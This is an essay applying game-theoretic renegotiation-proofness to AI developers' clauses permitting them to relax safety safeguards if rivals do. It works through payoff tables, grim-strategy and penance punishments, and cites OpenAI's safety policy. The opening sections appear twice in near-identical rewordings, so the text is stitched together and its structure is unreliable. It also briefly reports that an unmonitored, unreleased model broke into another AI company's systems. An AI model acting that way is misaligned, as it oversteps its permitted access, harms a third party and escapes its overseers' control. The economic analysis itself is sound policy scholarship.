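# Renegotiation-proofness of AI developers' threats to relax safeguards

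## Why a threat to relax safeguards may not be believed

Companies that build the most capable AI models put money and time into safeguards to keep those models from causing severe harm. These safeguards include testing, security, limits on use and sometimes holding a model back. Some companies have written into their safety policies that they may loosen these safeguards, or end a delay, if a competitor goes ahead without comparable protection. Such a provision is a relaxation clause. It can be read as simple permission for a company to avoid burdens that its competitors escape, or as a threat, since a competitor that knows of the clause has to consider that it could lose any lead it gained by going ahead unprotected. Economists began to define renegotiation-proofness in the late 1980s. Roughly, a threat is renegotiation-proof if the parties would not all prefer to abandon it when the time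 came to carry it out.

Suppose developer A keeps costly safeguards and announces that it may relax them if developer B releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar clause in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide what protection a model needs. If OpenAI can confirm that another developer has released such a system, it may lower its own requirements, though not all the way to the other developer's level. The clause may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was redrafting the policy. The article also reported that one safeguard, OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable training runs, uses roughly 20% extra computing power.

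The theory comes from economics, where it is usually applied to pairs of competing firms, and little published work applies it to AI developers. The game below is therefore an illustration. Its payoffs are hypothetical round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and changing them would change the thresholds.

### Two developers, round after round

Suppose that in each round, say one generation of models, A and B each decide whether to keep full safeguards or relax them, and neither sees the other's choice until the round ends. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

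| | B keeps safeguards | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A relaxes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A payoff stands for everything a developer cares about in that round, including its revenue, its place in the race and its exposure to a disaster. If one developer relaxes alone, it saves the cost of safeguards, pulls ahead and gets 5, while the other pays that cost, falls behind and gets 0. If both relax, neither gains a lead and both face more danger, so each gets 1. Under mutual restraint, where both keep full safeguards, each gets 3. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI argues a lab holding back on its own can lose ground and describes its own pause in training as a competitive disadvantage.

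A single round is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by relaxing its safeguards, whatever B does: it gets 5 instead of 3 if B is restrained, and 1 instead of 0 if B relaxes. B faces the same choice, so both relax and each gets 1, though each would get 3 if both stayed restrained.

Everything below depends on both developers preferring mutual restraint (3) to mutual relaxation (1). OpenAI's November 2026 post *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, offers some evidence that they do, since it calls for safety standards that all the leading labs would share. But a public call for common rules is easy to make, and a developer that felt sure of winning an unrestrained race would value that race at more than 3 and so have no reason to renegotiate.

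### The threat to relax for good

Repetition lets A threaten to relax its safeguards in later rounds. The force of the threat depends on how much B cares about those rounds. The discount factor, δ, measures this as the weight, between 0 and 1, that a developer gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. With δ at 0.9, a payoff of 3 next round counts as 2.7 today. The discount factor can also include the chance that there will be no next round. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen 2005) explains that a game with the same small probability of ending each round behaves like an endless one with somewhat heavier discounting. But if everyone knows which round is the last, nobody would keep safeguards in it, so nobody has a reason to keep them in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

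Suppose each developer keeps its safeguards as long as both have always kept theirs, but relaxes them for good if either ever relaxes. Rasmusen calls this the Grim Strategy. In a 1986 article on repeated games, Fudenberg and Maskin trace the idea to the economist James Friedman. In his version, after any deviation, the players go back to acting as they would in a single round for the rest of the game.

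Does it hold B back? It is convenient to express a whole stream of payoffs as a discounted average, with weight 1 − δ on the current round and weight δ on the average of everything after it. Staying restrained gives B an average of 3. A lapse, meaning a departure from the safeguards that the other developer is keeping, gives B 5 once and then 1 forever:

(1 − δ) × 5 + δ × 1 = 5 − 4δ

This is no more than 3 exactly when δ is at least 1/2. When δ is 0.8, a lapse is worth 1.8 to B, far below the 3 it gives up. When δ is 0.4, a lapse is worth 3.4, so B lapses. The threshold is 1/2 because B gains 2 once by lapsing and then loses 2 in every later round. Rasmusen's example has different payoffs (5 for cooperating, 10 for cheating, 0 afterwards) but has the same threshold for the same reason.

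A must also be willing to carry out its threat when the time comes. Once B has lapsed, A's rule is to relax forever, but A might do better by ignoring the rule. Economists test this by checking whether the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain by departing from its strategy alone, after any history of play. If B is going to stay relaxed, A gets 1 per round by staying relaxed too and 0 in any round in which it restores its safeguards alone. The same holds for B, so neither has a reason to restore its safeguards first. The permanent threat is therefore credible by the standard test, and fairly patient developers can use it to sustain mutual restraint.

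### What both developers want after a lapse

After B lapses, each developer can expect an average of 1 per round from then on, compared with 3 before the lapse. This expected average from a given point onward is called the continuation payoff. Mutual relaxation is Pareto-dominated by mutual restraint, meaning that it is worse for every player. Neither developer can get back to 3 alone, which is why the threat passed the test. But they can return to it immediately if one proposes that they forget the lapse and start again, since the other gains 2 per round by agreeing. A joint decision to drop a planned punishment and return to something all the players prefer is called a renegotiation.

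B can work this out beforehand. If it expects A to agree, a lapse earns it 5 once and 3 in every later round. The discounted average is 5 − 2δ, which is more than 3 for any δ below 1, so B gains from lapsing however patient it is. B still comes out ahead if the talks take a round to conclude, because it gains 2 now and loses 2 one round later, when the loss counts for slightly less.

Even if B is not certain of being forgiven, the threat weakens as its confidence grows. Suppose B expects a quick reconciliation with probability p and permanent relaxation otherwise. Its continuation payoff after a lapse is then 1 + 2p, and the threat deters it only if δ is at least 1/(2 − p). The required δ rises from 1/2 when p is 0 to 2/3 when p is 0.5 and about 0.91 when p is 0.9.

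Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, one of the founding papers on the subject, raise this objection to the threat of permanent punishment in the prisoner's dilemma. They find the usual defence of the threat inconsistent. The defence is that cooperation is sustainable because both players would carry out endless mutual punishment if either cheated. But if the players believe that cooperation is sustainable, one instance of cheating gives them no reason to stop believing it, whatever they agreed to do in that event.

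Forgiveness then undermines the cooperation it was meant to preserve. If A always forgives, B can lapse again in every later round. A will not accept zero each time, so it stops keeping safeguards and both end up with 1. Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes with the same title as the earlier paper, shows the paradox in a two-round game. In the first round, the players would like an outcome worth 4 to each, but either can get 5 by cheating. The second round has two possible equilibria, one worth 3 to each player and one worth 1. If cheating leads to the worse equilibrium, a cheat gains 1 and then loses 2, so a reasonably patient player cooperates. That works if the players settle their plan at the start and never speak again. But, Ray asks, "what if we cannot turn off the conversation?" Then they will talk before the second round and will not choose the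 equilibrium worth 1, so cheating in the first round goes unpunished and the players cannot sustain the outcome worth 4.

One objection is that this assumes too much. As Ray concedes, individual rationality does not require two players to pick the better of two equilibria, and the repeated game has a great many. Relaxing in every round from the beginning is one of them, so A and B might get stuck at 1. Farrell and Maskin reply that anyone who expects the players to reach mutual restraint in the first place already assumes they can find a good equilibrium by talking. It would be odd if they had that ability before the lapse and lost it afterwards. I see no easy way around this for AI developers in particular, because anyone who hopes a relaxation clause will support a common standard is relying on the same capacity for agreement that would let the developers call off the punishment.

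## Why a threat to relax safeguards may not be believed

Companies that build the most capable AI models spend money and time on safeguards against severe harm, including testing, security, limits on use and, at times, holding a model back. Some companies' safety policies contain a relaxation clause, which says they may loosen these safeguards, or end a delay, if a competitor goes ahead without comparable protection. The clause can be read simply as permission, with the company declining to bind itself to restrictions that its competitors escape. It can also be read as a threat, because a competitor that knows of the clause has to consider that it could lose any lead it gained by going ahead unprotected. Economists began to define renegotiation-proofness, a property of threats, in the late 1980s. Roughly, a threat is renegotiation-proof if the parties would not all prefer to abandon it when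 the time came to carry it out.

Suppose developer A keeps costly safeguards and announces that it may relax them if developer B releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide what protection a model needs, contains a similar clause. If OpenAI can confirm that another developer has released such a system, it may lower its own requirements, though not all the way to the other developer's level. This clause may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was redrafting the policy. As an example of what safeguards cost, the same article reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable training runs uses roughly 20% extra computing power.

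The theory comes from economics, where it is usually applied to pairs of competing firms, and little published work applies it to AI developers. The game below is therefore an illustration. Its payoffs are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Nobody has measured them, and different payoffs would change the thresholds.

### Two developers, round after round

Suppose that in each round, say one generation of models, A and B each decide whether to keep full safeguards or relax them, and neither sees the other's choice until the round ends. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

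| | B keeps safeguards | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps safeguards | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A relaxes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A payoff represents everything a developer cares about in that round: its revenue, its place in the race and its exposure to a disaster. A developer that relaxes alone saves the cost of safeguards and pulls ahead, which is worth 5. The one that stays restrained pays that cost, falls behind and gets 0. If both relax, neither gains a lead and both face more danger, so each gets 1. If both keep full safeguards, which is mutual restraint, each gets 3. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a company post, reports OpenAI's argument that a lab holding back on its own can lose ground, and says OpenAI describes its own pause in training as a competitive disadvantage.

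A single round is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by relaxing its safeguards whether or not B does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if B is restrained and 1 instead of 0 if B is not. B faces the same choice, so both relax and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both stayed restrained.

Everything below depends on both developers preferring mutual restraint, valued at 3, to mutual relaxation, valued at 1. There is some evidence that they do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 post by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. But a public call for common rules requires little of a developer, and one that felt sure of winning an unrestrained race might value that race at more than 3, in which case it would have no reason to renegotiate.

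### The threat to relax for good

Because the game repeats, A can threaten B with what it will do in later rounds. The threat's force depends on how much B cares about those rounds. This is measured by the discount factor, δ, which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a developer gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. With δ at 0.9, a payoff of 3 next round counts as 2.7 today. The discount factor can also include the chance that there will be no next round. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen 2005) explains that a game that may end at any time, with the same small probability each round, behaves like an endless one with discounting. But if everyone knows in advance which round is the last, nobody would keep safeguards in it. Nobody then has a reason to keep them in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

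Suppose each developer keeps its safeguards until either one relaxes, and then relaxes its own for good. Rasmusen calls this the Grim Strategy. Fudenberg and Maskin, in a 1986 article on repeated games, credit the economist James Friedman with strategies of this type, in which the players respond to any departure by playing the rest of the game as they would play a single round.

Does it hold B back? It is convenient to express a whole stream of payoffs as a discounted average, with weight 1 − δ on the current round and weight δ on the average of everything after it. Staying restrained gives B an average of 3. A lapse, meaning a departure from the safeguards that the other developer is keeping, gives B 5 once and then 1 forever:

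(1 − δ) × 5 + δ × 1 = 5 − 4δ

A lapse is worth no more to B than the 3 it gives up exactly when δ is at least 1/2. With δ at 0.8 a lapse is worth 1.8, so B does not lapse. With δ at 0.4 it is worth 3.4, and B lapses. The threshold is 1/2 because B gains 2 once by lapsing and then loses 2 in every later round. Rasmusen's example has different payoffs (5 for cooperating, 10 for cheating, 0 afterwards) but the same threshold, for the same reason.

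A must also be willing to carry out its threat when the time comes. Once B has lapsed, A's rule requires it to relax forever, but A might do better by ignoring the rule. Economists test this by asking whether the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from them alone after any history of play. The permanent threat passes this test. If B is going to stay relaxed, A gets 1 per round by staying relaxed too and 0 in any round in which it restores its safeguards alone. The same holds for B, so neither has a reason to restore its safeguards first. The threat is therefore credible by the standard test, and fairly patient developers can use it to sustain mutual restraint.

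### What both developers want after a lapse

Once B has lapsed, each developer's continuation payoff, the average it can expect per round from that point on, is 1. Before the lapse it was 3. Mutual restraint therefore Pareto-dominates mutual relaxation, meaning that every player is better off with it. Neither developer can get back to 3 alone, which is why the threat passed the test, but together they can do it at once. If one proposes that they forget the lapse and start again, the other gains 2 per round by agreeing. A renegotiation is a joint decision like this to drop a planned punishment and return to something all the players prefer.

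B can work this out beforehand. If it expects A to agree, it gets 5 in the round it lapses and 3 in every later round. Its discounted average is 5 − 2δ, which is more than 3 for any δ below 1, so B gains from lapsing however patient it is. B still gains if the talks take a round to conclude, because it gains 2 now and loses 2 one round later, and the later loss weighs slightly less.

The threat weakens gradually as B grows more confident of reconciliation, so it can fail even if B isn't certain. Suppose B gives probability p to an immediate reconciliation and otherwise expects safeguards to stay relaxed for good. Its continuation payoff after a lapse is then 1 + 2p, and the threat restrains it only if δ is at least 1/(2 − p). The required δ rises from 1/2 when p is 0 to 2/3 when p is 0.5, and to about 0.91 when p is 0.9.

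Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, one of the founding papers on the subject, raise this objection to the permanent threat in the prisoner's dilemma. They see an inconsistency in the usual defence of the threat, which holds that the players can sustain cooperation because both would really punish each other forever if either cheated. But if the players believe they can sustain cooperation, one instance of cheating gives them no reason to abandon it, whatever they agreed beforehand.

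If A always forgives, B can lapse again in every later round. A will not accept 0 every time, so it stops keeping safeguards and both end at 1, which means forgiveness fails to preserve cooperation. Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, lecture notes with the same title as the earlier paper, shows this paradox in a two-round game. In the first round the players would like an outcome worth 4 to each, but either can get 5 by cheating. The second round has a good equilibrium worth 3 to each player and a bad one worth 1. If cheating leads to the bad one, a cheat gains 1 and then loses 2, so a reasonably patient player does not cheat. This works if the players settle their plan at the start and never speak again. But, Ray asks, "what if we cannot turn off the conversation?" If they can talk before the second round, they will probably not choose the equilibrium worth 1. Cheating in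 the first round would then go unpunished, so the players could not sustain the outcome worth 4.

One can object that this argument assumes the players will pick the better of two equilibria, which individual rationality does not require, as Ray concedes. The repeated game has many equilibria, including one in which A and B relax in every round from the beginning, and perhaps they would get stuck there. Farrell and Maskin answer that anyone who expects the players to reach a good equilibrium in the first place already assumes that they can negotiate their way to it. It would be odd if they had that ability before the lapse and lost it afterwards. The same answer seems to apply to AI developers. Anyone who hopes that a relaxation clause will sustain a common standard is relying on the developers' ability to reach agreement, which would also let them call off the punishment.

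AI developers certainly talk to each other. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reported in September that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted the industry to put competition aside over safety risks and suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon. This is only limited evidence that developers would return to cooperation after a breach, because discussing a pact while everyone is behaving well is easier than forgiving a company that has just broken one. The wronged developer may be angry or may doubt the other's word, and the simple model accounts for neither.

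In Farrell and Maskin's account, what happened earlier can still affect which of several continuations the players follow, as long as they would not all prefer another. If the past could never affect what players do next, no threat could work, and repetition would never help anyone cooperate. The problem is with punishments that hurt the punisher as well as the offender, and relaxing safeguards permanently is a clear example.

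### Two doubts of a different kind

People may disbelieve a relaxation clause for reasons other than renegotiation, and these call for other remedies. They may doubt that A, acting alone, would want to carry it out. A would want to carry out the permanent threat, as the comparison of 1 with 0 showed, but this is not true of some familiar threats. Under tit-for-tat, each developer copies what the other did in the previous round. If B lapses once and both then follow the rule, B gets 5, then 0, then 5 again, and A gets the same sequence starting one round later. B's decision whether to lapse and A's decision whether to punish therefore depend on the same comparison, between alternating 5 and 0 and a steady 3. With the payoffs above, the steady 3 is worth more whenever δ exceeds 2/3. B would then not lapse, but if it did, an equally patient A would do better to overlook the lapse and keep its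 safeguards than to punish it. Rasmusen makes the general point that tit-for-tat is almost never subgame-perfect in the endlessly repeated game without discounting. A can decide not to punish on its own, whereas renegotiation requires both developers to agree.

The game also assumes that each developer learns after every round what the other did, but real safeguards are hard to see from outside. OpenAI's clause applies only if the company can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable protection. Even insiders can misjudge their own position. Constantin reports that OpenAI underestimated what an unreleased model could do, and so had no monitoring running on it when it broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. If A needs one extra round to notice a lapse by B, B collects 5 twice before the punishment begins, and the δ needed to restrain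 B rises from 1/2 to about 0.71. Better inspection would lower that figure but would not prevent renegotiation, because two developers who both know exactly what happened can still agree to forgo the punishment.

Suppose that A can see every lapse and would carry out its threat if it didn't talk to B first. That leaves the questions of when a threat to relax safeguards is credible if the developers can talk after a lapse, and how large a relaxation A should threaten. A larger relaxation would frighten B more if B believed the threat, but where both developers would suffer from it, they would also gain more by calling it off.

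## Farrell and Maskin's test applied to two developers

If the developers can talk after a lapse, they will agree to skip any punishment that leaves both of them worse off than mutual restraint. Farrell and Maskin turned this idea into a definition. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) if none of its continuation payoffs Pareto-dominates another. This comparison covers the payoffs after every possible history, including histories that should never happen if the players follow the equilibrium. The players therefore never reach a point where they would all rather switch to a different part of the same equilibrium.

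The permanent threat fails this test, because its list includes both 3 for each developer and 1 for each.

A shorter punishment of the same kind also fails. Call any response in which both developers run with relaxed safeguards at the same time a matching punishment, and suppose it lasts one round before both restore their safeguards. After a lapse, each developer's continuation payoff is 1 + 2δ, or 2.6 when δ is 0.8, which is still below 3. One round would not deter B even if A insisted on it, because B would lose no more than it would from talks that take a round to conclude. A longer punishment would hurt B more, but it would hurt A equally. A matching punishment of any length gives each developer an average payoff below 3, so both gain by cancelling it.

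Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) report in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* that economists largely agree that a credible equilibrium must at least be WRP but disagree about what else to require.

### Farrell's conjecture and van Damme's answer

Some threats can survive renegotiation. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, using punishments that the punishing player always profits from carrying out. This refuted a conjecture in a 1983 manuscript by Farrell that only the single-round outcome would survive in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For A and B, that outcome means relaxing in every round. A review of the version of van Damme's paper published in 1989 calls Farrell's conjecture "spectacularly wrong". Farrell and Maskin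 (1989), in a three-page reply titled *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, acknowledged that van Damme had refuted a claim in early versions of their notes.

The punishment that works is penance. After B lapses, it restores its safeguards first, while A stays relaxed for a set time before restoring its own. This penalizes B for the lapse and compensates A for it.

None of these economists was writing about AI developers, so the conclusions about safeguards below are extrapolations from their results.

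### One round of penance

Suppose penance lasts one round. If B lapses, it gets 5 in that round, 0 in the next and 3 from then on. Compared with a steady 3, B gains 2 now and loses 3 a round later, so it does not benefit from lapsing if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3.

B must also be willing to do the penance, which means keeping its safeguards through a round in which A does not. B could get 1 instead of 0 in that round by leaving its safeguards relaxed. If refusing restarts the penance, B gains 1 now but gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round, so it accepts if 3δ is at least 1, or δ is at least 1/3. Any developer patient enough to resist lapsing is therefore patient enough to do its penance if it lapses anyway, perhaps by mistake.

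A has no reason to stop early. While B does its penance A gets 5, the highest payoff in the game.

What if B asks A to forget the whole thing? With δ at 0.8, the continuation payoffs at the start of the penance are:

B: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4

A: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4

B would gain 0.6 from an immediate return to mutual restraint, but A would lose 0.4, so A refuses. If A lapses instead, their positions are reversed. The plan can therefore produce three pairs of continuation payoffs (3 each, 3.4 and 2.4, or 2.4 and 3.4). No pair is better for both developers than another, so the plan is WRP.

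The table compares four responses to a lapse by B when δ is 0.8. At that value, B lapses unless its continuation payoff after lapsing is 2.5 or less.

| Response to B's lapse | A's continuation payoff | B's continuation payoff | Harsh enough to deter B? | Would both rather cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, permanent | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Matching, one round | 2.6 | 2.6 | No | Yes |
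| Penance, one round | 3.4 | 2.4 | Yes | No |
| Penance, two rounds | 3.72 | 1.92 | Yes | No |

Under penance, as under tit-for-tat, A relaxes its safeguards in the round after B's lapse while B keeps its own. But under penance B accepts this as punishment for its lapse and does not retaliate, so the episode ends there.

One round of penance requires more patience than the permanent threat, which needed a δ of only 1/2. Two rounds are enough to deter B once δ is about 0.46, but B will accept two rounds at 0 only if δ is about 0.58 or more. Developers whose δ lies between 0.58 and 0.67 could therefore use two rounds where one would be too mild. Cooperation at a δ as low as 1/2 requires a penance of intermediate severity, such as two rounds in which B keeps its safeguards with probability 2/3. This works if A can observe the probability B used as well as the result, as Farrell and Maskin assume.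 Their reply to van Damme states that, in the prisoner's dilemma generally, renegotiation-proof cooperation is possible for the same values of δ as ordinary subgame-perfect cooperation. In this game, the possibility of talking after a lapse rules out some punishments but does not reduce what the developers can achieve.

### The general condition

Farrell and Maskin generalise the idea behind penance in their Theorem 1, which covers any two-player game with a finite number of actions. Suppose the players have agreed on average payoffs v_A and v_B, each more than that player could secure alone. For any pair of actions a, write g_A(a) for what A gets from it, and c_B(a) for the most B could get by choosing its best reply to A's part of the pair. To punish B, the players need an action pair a^B that satisfies two inequalities:

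c_B(a^B) < v_B and g_A(a^B) ≥ v_A

The inequality for c_B means that B does worse than under the agreement even if it plays its best response to the punishment. The inequality for g_A means that A does at least as well while punishing as it did under the agreement, so A won't agree to stop. Punishing A requires another action pair, a^A, that satisfies the same inequalities with the players' roles swapped. If both pairs exist, the agreed payoffs are WRP whenever δ is close enough to 1.

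Conversely, if the agreed payoffs are WRP for some δ below 1, punishing pairs must exist, though they may satisfy the condition only with "no more than" in place of "less than".

In the developers' game, A can punish B by relaxing its safeguards while B keeps its own. This gives A 5, which is above 3. B's best reply would be to relax as well, which would give B only 1, below 3. A matching punishment, in which both relax, is equally harsh on B by this measure because B's best reply is also worth 1, but it fails the test because A gets only 1.

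Farrell and Maskin prove that the inequalities are sufficient by constructing a plan from them. After B cheats, the players use a^B for enough rounds that B loses more than it gained, and then return to the agreement. If B cheats during its punishment, the punishment restarts. If A fails to carry out the punishment, B's punishment stops and A's begins.

The converse matters more for judging whether a threat can work at all. Ray's argument for it starts with the continuation that is worst for B or, if several are equally bad, the one A likes best. A must get at least v_A from it, because otherwise both players would rather go back to the agreement. Its opening actions must also give A at least that much. If they gave A less, the later part of the plan would be better for A and, since the plan is WRP, no better for B, so it would have been the continuation chosen at the start. The opening actions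 must also keep B's payoff low even when B makes its best reply, because otherwise B would deviate, knowing that nothing worse could follow.

Farrell and Maskin's published proof assumed that two players randomising independently could produce a payoff that, in general, they can reach only by coordinating their random choices. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) identified this error thirty years later in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*. It affects agreements that no single pair of actions can produce. The players then have to reach the agreed average payoff by varying their actions over time, without ever arriving at a point where both would prefer another part of the plan.

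In an earlier working paper, *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, Günther (2017) gives a counterexample with two actions per player. One combination of actions gives each player 2, another gives the first player 4 and the second nothing, and the other two give both players nothing. The agreement gives the first player 2.5 and the second 1. The original construction requires a payoff beyond that point, which the players cannot reach by randomising independently. Günther at first held that the theorem's conditions were still correct and only the proof needed repair. The 2019 article instead uses slightly more demanding conditions. As Kivinen and Kuzmics explain them, at least one of the two inequalities for the punisher must be strict, so that at least one player does strictly better when punishing than under the agreement.

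The penance result for A and B does not depend on the faulty step. A single pair of actions produces their agreement, and each gets 5 instead of 3 when punishing.

It is less clear how far the result carries over to other kinds of competition. Farrell and Maskin call the prisoner's dilemma "atypical" because a player can do very well while holding an offender to the worst payoff anyone can force on it. In a standard model where firms choose quantities, they find that a collusive agreement is WRP only if each firm gets more than a ninth of the joint profit. In one where firms choose prices, each needs almost a third, because if a punisher charges a profitable price, the offender can undercut it and take that profit. The payoffs used here assume that a developer under penance can't win customers from a rival running with relaxed safeguards. If it could, AI developers might resemble the price-setting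 firms.

Renegotiation can even destroy all cooperation. Farrell and Maskin use a variant of stone-paper-scissors to construct a game whose only WRP outcome is to play the single-round equilibrium forever. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, show that a slight change to the payoffs of such a game restores an efficient WRP equilibrium, and that nearly all two-player games with finitely many actions have at least one when the players are patient enough. In those games some efficient agreement survives, though it may not be the one a particular player wants.

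### The strong test

The weak test compares the parts of an equilibrium only with each other, so a plan can pass even if both developers do badly under it. Suppose A and B relax in every round, whatever has happened before. Each always expects a payoff of 1, so no part of the plan is better than any other, and the plan is WRP. But if the developers know about penance, which is also WRP and would give them 3 each, they have good reason to switch to it.

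Farrell and Maskin therefore define a stricter standard. A WRP equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if no continuation payoff of any other WRP equilibrium Pareto-dominates any of its own. They concede that this standard may be too strict, because it can rule out an equilibrium because of an alternative that is not truly credible itself. Some games have no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium, including their price-setting model when the firms are very patient.

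Penance passes the test in the developers' game because even its punishments are efficient, meaning that no feasible outcome gives both developers more. Let x be A's average payoff and y be B's. The sum 3x + 2y is 15 under mutual restraint, 15 when A relaxes alone, 10 when B relaxes alone and 5 when both relax, so no mixture of these outcomes can exceed 15, whatever the order or discounting. During B's penance, A's payoff is 3.4 and B's is 2.4, and 3 × 3.4 + 2 × 2.4 = 15. Any outcome better for both developers would push the sum above 15, which is impossible. The same argument with A and B swapped covers A's penance, and mutual restraint is efficient too. Therefore, no other WRP equilibrium can improve on any of these three outcomes for both developers.

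This assumes that the developers can't pay each other. If payoffs could be transferred like money, the two together would have 6 a round under mutual restraint but only 5.8 on average from the start of a one-round penance, so B could pay A to skip the penance and leave both slightly better off. A would need at least 0.4 a round to agree. If B bargained well enough to pay only that, it would keep 2.6, slightly more than the 2.5 that would deter it, so it would gain by lapsing. A two-round penance solves the problem when δ is 0.8, because A could then hold out for 3.72, leaving B at most 2.28 however well it bargained.

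### A developer that does not want to relax

So far A has been happy to punish because relaxing alone is worth 5 to it. Now suppose A is more worried than B about what its own models might do without full safeguards, so relaxing alone is worth only 2.5 to it. Every other payoff stays the same. A now likes mutual restraint best, so it isn't tempted to relax while B is restrained.

If B lapses and penance begins with δ at 0.8, B's continuation payoff is 2.4 as before, and A's is now:

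0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.9

When B proposes to skip the penance, A gains by agreeing. A's continuation payoff under the penance is 2.5 + 0.5δ, which is below the 3 it gets by skipping it for every δ below 1, however patient A is. B lapses because it knows A will agree to skip the penance.

No other punishment would work either. Only mutual restraint gives A as much as 3, and if A keeps its safeguards, B can get 5 by relaxing. So no pair of actions satisfies the theorem's inequalities. Those inequalities are necessary whatever the value of δ, so no WRP equilibrium can give these two developers 3 each.

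Kivinen and Kuzmics find a similar limit in a different setting, where a decision-maker repeatedly relies on an expert with somewhat different aims. The decision-maker does best when it gets honest advice and acts on it purely in its own interest. Any other outcome gives it less, so it cannot punish the expert without hurting itself, and it cannot get close to its best payoff in any WRP equilibrium.

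A's threat still looks sound by the ordinary standard, because if B relaxes its safeguards, A would rather do the same than hold back alone. But A cannot credibly threaten to stay relaxed once B has offered to stop.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. In the model, a government that catches the other secretly advancing restarts its own development if recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. That condition concerns what one government wants to do on its own. A safety-minded developer can meet the equivalent condition and still fail to deter a rival, if the rival expects that it can gain from a lapse and then immediately apologise and return to the agreement.

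A's threat to relax is credible if relaxing alone is worth at least as much to A as mutual restraint. If it is worth less, A would rather forgive B. The temptation that might lead A to lapse first therefore also makes it willing to punish B, and the developer with the most to lose from its own relaxation has the least credible threat to relax.

A would not need a threat if B also preferred mutual restraint to relaxing alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on rivalry between states, argues that a race to build artificial superintelligence is better described as a trust dilemma than as a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, both sides prefer cooperation to defection but would rather defect than be the only one cooperating. If relaxing alone were worth 2.5 to both A and B, neither would want to relax while it expected the other to keep its safeguards, and mutual restraint would last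 without any punishment. The difficult case is a safety-minded developer facing a rival that still prefers relaxing alone to mutual restraint.

In that case A can still sustain an agreement if it accepts worse terms. Suppose it lets B relax alone in one round out of five while keeping its own safeguards throughout. A then averages about 2.4 and B about 3.4. If B relaxes more often than agreed, A can respond by relaxing alone, which gives it 2.5 and so leaves it no worse off than under the agreement. The theorem's inequalities hold, and the agreement is WRP if both developers are patient enough. But A has made its threat credible by giving up part of the restraint it wanted to protect. With this kind of penance, the agreement can't give A more on average than it gets from relaxing alone, so a developer that valued lone relaxation at 2 would have to concede still more. The agreement also fails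 the strong test, because A's lone relaxation is now wasteful, and partway through the penance both developers would prefer to switch to a slightly different agreement of the same kind.

This assumes that B knows A's payoffs. If it doesn't, A's threat may still have some deterrent effect. Suppose B thinks there is a probability q that relaxing alone is worth 5 to A. B expects A to insist on one round of penance if it is, and to forgive immediately otherwise. With δ at 0.8, B's expected continuation payoff after a lapse is 3 − 0.6q, which is low enough to deter it only if q is at least 5/6. This figure is rough, since a safety-minded A would have a reason to bluff and B would have a reason to test it. Still, B has to be fairly sure that A would benefit from relaxing alone, and a developer that has spent years warning about the dangers of weak safeguards will have trouble persuading B of that.

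## Other definitions of renegotiation-proofness and where they disagree

Farrell and Maskin's test rules out every matching punishment, because A and B would both rather go back to mutual restraint and get 3. The test assumes they can still get 3, but mutual restraint will not last if they cancel every punishment. Economists disagree about what players in this position can renegotiate to, and the answer determines whether mutual relaxation can be a credible punishment.

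The definitions below are the economists' own. The figures for A and B come from applying them to the game above, with δ = 0.8 unless stated otherwise.

Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray arrived at the WRP definition independently of Farrell and Maskin, also published it in 1989, and called the property internal consistency. Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, note that Bernheim and Ray, unlike Farrell and Maskin, leave out randomised actions. One round of penance involves no randomising, so internal consistency also rules out matching punishments and allows penance.

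Ray has since argued that a plan can pass this test and still give players a reason to abandon it. Suppose two players expect to use only two equilibria, each favouring a different player. Neither equilibrium is better for both players, so the pair passes. But if the players expect to keep using both equilibria, they can also alternate between the two, which gives them a range of rewards and punishments. These may let them sustain a first-round outcome that both greatly prefer to the one in their original plan.

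### If they forgive once, they will forgive again

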